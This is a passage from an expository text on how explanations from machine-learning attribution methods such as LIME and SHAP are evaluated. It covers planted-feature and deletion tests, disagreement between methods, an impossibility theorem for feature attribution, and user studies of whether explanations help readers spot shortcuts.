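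Other studies have planted features without changing the labels. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) trained models in which some features should matter more than others. Some explanation methods were more likely than others to overstate the importance of unimportant features. Zhou and colleagues object that a network trained on such a dataset can rely only on the background and ignore the object in front of it, even if the object also predicts the label. They found a similar problem in a study of dogs and birds by Adebayo and colleagues (2020), which assumed that a network would use only the background. A network trained on those pictures could recognise the classes from either the background or the animal alone.

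### From planted features to natural ones

A poor result on a planted feature is worrying because the feature is usually easy to find. It is often the only useful information in the picture and lies in a known place. Natural shortcuts can be harder to find because they can be spread across the whole picture and work alongside real evidence.

A good result is therefore less informative. With random labels, Zhou and colleagues know that the network relies on the watermark, but that network is unlike an ordinary classifier. With $r=0.8$, the birds alone would predict the label 80% of the time. A network with 95% accuracy must use the watermark, but it may also use the birds, so nobody knows what share of the attribution the watermark should get.

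*AttributionLab* (2023) uses fully synthetic settings, so the right answer is certain. It acknowledges that these settings may seem primitive compared with real data and networks, and presents them as a laboratory for checking methods before use.

Shortcuts that occur naturally in the data can sometimes provide a test too, as the identification codes on scanned pages did. However, researchers had to know about the codes to recognise them in an explanation.

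Someone who already suspects an artefact can run the model with and without it. Zhou and colleagues point out that explanations are supposed to help with artefacts nobody has thought of. A planted-feature test checks whether the explanation credits the right region, but not whether a reader who doesn't know about the artefact would notice it.

### Deletion tests

When researchers do not know which features are the right ones, they often test explanations by deletion. They remove the highest-ranked feature, run the model, remove the next one, and so on. If the ranking is good, the model's output should fall quickly.

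For the spam message, LIME ranks "free" and "prize" above "meeting". Deleting the words in that order gives spam probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20, which average 0.20. Starting with "meeting" instead gives 0.90, 0.40 and 0.20, which average 0.50. The lower average favours LIME's ranking.

But a deletion test often uses the same removal rule as the explanation. In the earlier photograph of a freight car, grey patches on the background lowered the probability far more than a grey patch on the car did. An explanation made with grey patches would therefore rank the background above the car, and a deletion test with grey patches would confirm that ranking, even though the network was probably reacting to the patches themselves. A different fill in the test would avoid this circularity, but it might distort the network's output in another way.

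Deletion tests also handle redundant features badly. Zhou and colleagues note that when either of two words is enough for the prediction, whichever word is deleted first will appear useless.

ROAR (Remove and Retrain), which Hooker and colleagues published in 2019, is designed to avoid testing a model on unfamiliar inputs. It removes the highest-ranked features from all the training and test data, then trains a new model. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed features contained important information. Because the new model was trained on inputs with missing features, grey patches are less likely to distort its predictions.

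However, retraining changes what the test measures. Suppose a model uses only $x_1$, and $x_2$ predicts the label equally well. An explanation correctly names $x_1$. If we remove $x_1$ and retrain, the new model learns to use $x_2$ and is just as accurate, so ROAR counts the correct explanation as a failure. Zhou and colleagues make this objection and add that different features often lead to the same accuracy.

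The gaps can also reveal the label. If an explanation always removes the top of images in one class and the bottom of images in another, a new network can tell the classes apart by the position of the gap, much as L2X encoded digits in the position of a single pixel. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label remains in the altered data, so an auditor who wants to know what the original model used needs a different test.

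### When methods disagree

Another check is to explain the same prediction with several methods. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues did this with six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5.

A rank correlation of 1 means that two lists have the same order, and −1 means that one reverses the other. For example, if a second method swaps the first and third of five features and also swaps the last two, the correlation is 0.5, and the two explanations name different features as the most important.

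Disagreement between methods doesn't show which explanation is wrong, or that any is, because the methods may measure different things, as a narrow kernel and the Shapley formula do for "free" in the spam example. Agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are right if the methods use the same features and removal rule, as LIME and integrated gradients did in the image tests.

Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which method is correct usually means asking which axioms one prefers. Their argument is less convincing when the reader has a specific question. An applicant who asks whether a higher income would raise the score can run the model with a higher income, and any explanation that suggests the wrong direction fails for that purpose.

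### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on answering questions of this kind. In their theorem, a user sees only the attributions for one input $x$. The user wants to distinguish two ways the output might respond, such as rising and falling, when one feature $j$ moves by up to a distance $\delta$ and the other features stay fixed.

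The theorem applies to methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline, which is the distribution that supplies replacement values.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function and is the same as if that function were the whole model.

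It also makes two assumptions about the setting:

- Feature $j$ can vary continuously over an interval that extends beyond $x_j\pm\delta$, and the baseline sometimes takes values in this interval that are more than $\delta$ from $x_j$.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. For each of the two responses, it must include every model that has this response near $x_j$, whatever the other features are, and continues elsewhere as a function with two linear pieces.

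Neural networks of moderate size usually meet the second assumption. Under these conditions, every rule for guessing the response from the attributions satisfies

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct guess across all models with the first response, and sensitivity is the same minimum for models with the second. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no rule can guarantee better results than a coin toss for every model in the class.

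The idea behind the proof is easy to see with one column. Suppose an applicant earns 40,000 and the reference income is 20,000. Two models give these credit scores:

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 30,000 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 40,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50,000 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 in both models. But earning more would raise this applicant's score in model A and lower it in model B. The attribution compares the applicant with the reference, so it doesn't show how the score changes near 40,000, which is what the applicant wants to know.

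The theorem therefore rules out using the sign of a SHAP value as a general guide to what an applicant should change. It also means that small changes in a feature can have an effect even when its SHAP value is zero.

The theorem does not apply, however, if the user knows that the model is linear, because the class of possible models is then too small. It also does not cover LIME, whose coefficients need not add up to the required difference. SHAP with marginal removal has both properties, but SHAP with conditional removal does not satisfy this definition of linearity, since it can give credit to a column that the model ignores. SHAP values still correctly divide the difference between the output and the baseline, as they are defined to do.

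The theorem is also a worst-case result, and training may rarely produce the models that the proof relies on. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add an average-case result. For the simple models $f(x)=ax^n-x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and for certain baselines, the attribution at $x=1$ has the opposite sign to the slope in 25% to 50% of cases.

They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 inputs per network, they checked whether attributions predicted the effect of moving a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

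These experiments provide little evidence about LIME's default software. The version tested fitted a line to inputs with random noise added, without quartile ranges or on/off features. The image questions were about single pixels, which would hardly affect any classifier. The results are more relevant to SHAP on tables, because Bilodeau and colleagues used the standard KernelSHAP software there.

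They propose testing the model directly by running it many times. They calculate that if a 5% change in ten pixels can alter the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 runs would detect the effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms, assuming a limit on how fast the output can change. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together, but a few dozen may be enough for a single column.

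Later papers often describe the theorem too broadly. Sarpong and Commey write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable. The theorem covers only complete and linear methods, and it doesn't concern disagreement between methods. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) says the theorem shows that linear models cannot capture very complex ones, although the proof needs only models with a simple shape outside the region of interest.

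*Sum-of-Parts* proves an impossibility result for simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and also proves that attributions for groups of features can avoid the problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* shows that when equally good models rank two correlated columns in opposite orders, a single ranking for all the models must either misdescribe one of them or leave the columns tied.

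### Do readers draw the right conclusion?

In the best-known user study of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

The participants were 27 students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two errors were on pictures of a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations.

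| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Explanations probably helped, because the change is large. But no comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, and both errors already pointed to snow. The shortcut was also unusually strong and easy to see as a region of the picture. The study doesn't show how often readers would notice a subtle shortcut, or whether they would reject a wrong explanation.

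Ribeiro and colleagues also recruited online workers with no expertise in machine learning to compare two classifiers of texts about Christianity and atheism. One had 94.0% accuracy on the usual test data but 57.3% on new web pages. The other, trained after many misleading words were removed, had 88.6% accuracy on the test data and 69.0% on the web pages. Workers saw explanations of six documents, with six words each, and most chose the classifier that did better on the web pages. They did best with LIME, but explanations from a simpler method that removed words one at a time also helped them.

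In another experiment, workers marked words they thought the worse classifier should not use. Ten workers started, and the process ran for three rounds, with 250 classifiers produced in the last round. Each worker took an average of 3.6 minutes per round. This is useful evidence because the workers' choices improved the classifier's accuracy on web pages they had never seen. But the result depended on a dataset in which the misleading words, such as names and header terms, looked irrelevant to anyone who read them.

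Tan and colleagues' later study was less favourable to LIME. Ten participants rated explanations of image predictions on a scale from 1 to 5. For correct predictions, they rated how well the explanation matched their own understanding, and for wrong predictions, how well it helped them see why the prediction was wrong.

| Prediction | LIME | GLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.96 | 3.37 |
| Wrong | 2.33 | 3.42 |

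LIME scored lowest on wrong predictions, where an explanation should be most useful. But the study was small, and the researchers were testing their own method. The ratings measure how helpful people found the explanations, not whether the conclusions they drew were true.

Zhou and colleagues warn against treating agreement with human judgement as proof that an explanation is correct. If a classifier relies on a watermark, a correct explanation should surprise a doctor. Smooth heat maps may look more convincing, but the model's real dependence on pixels may not be smooth.

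Experts can also read too much into a number. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival in the analysis. A zero can also result from effects that cancel out, as with the word "bad" in "not bad". Running the analysis with and without each criterion would test its effect more directly.
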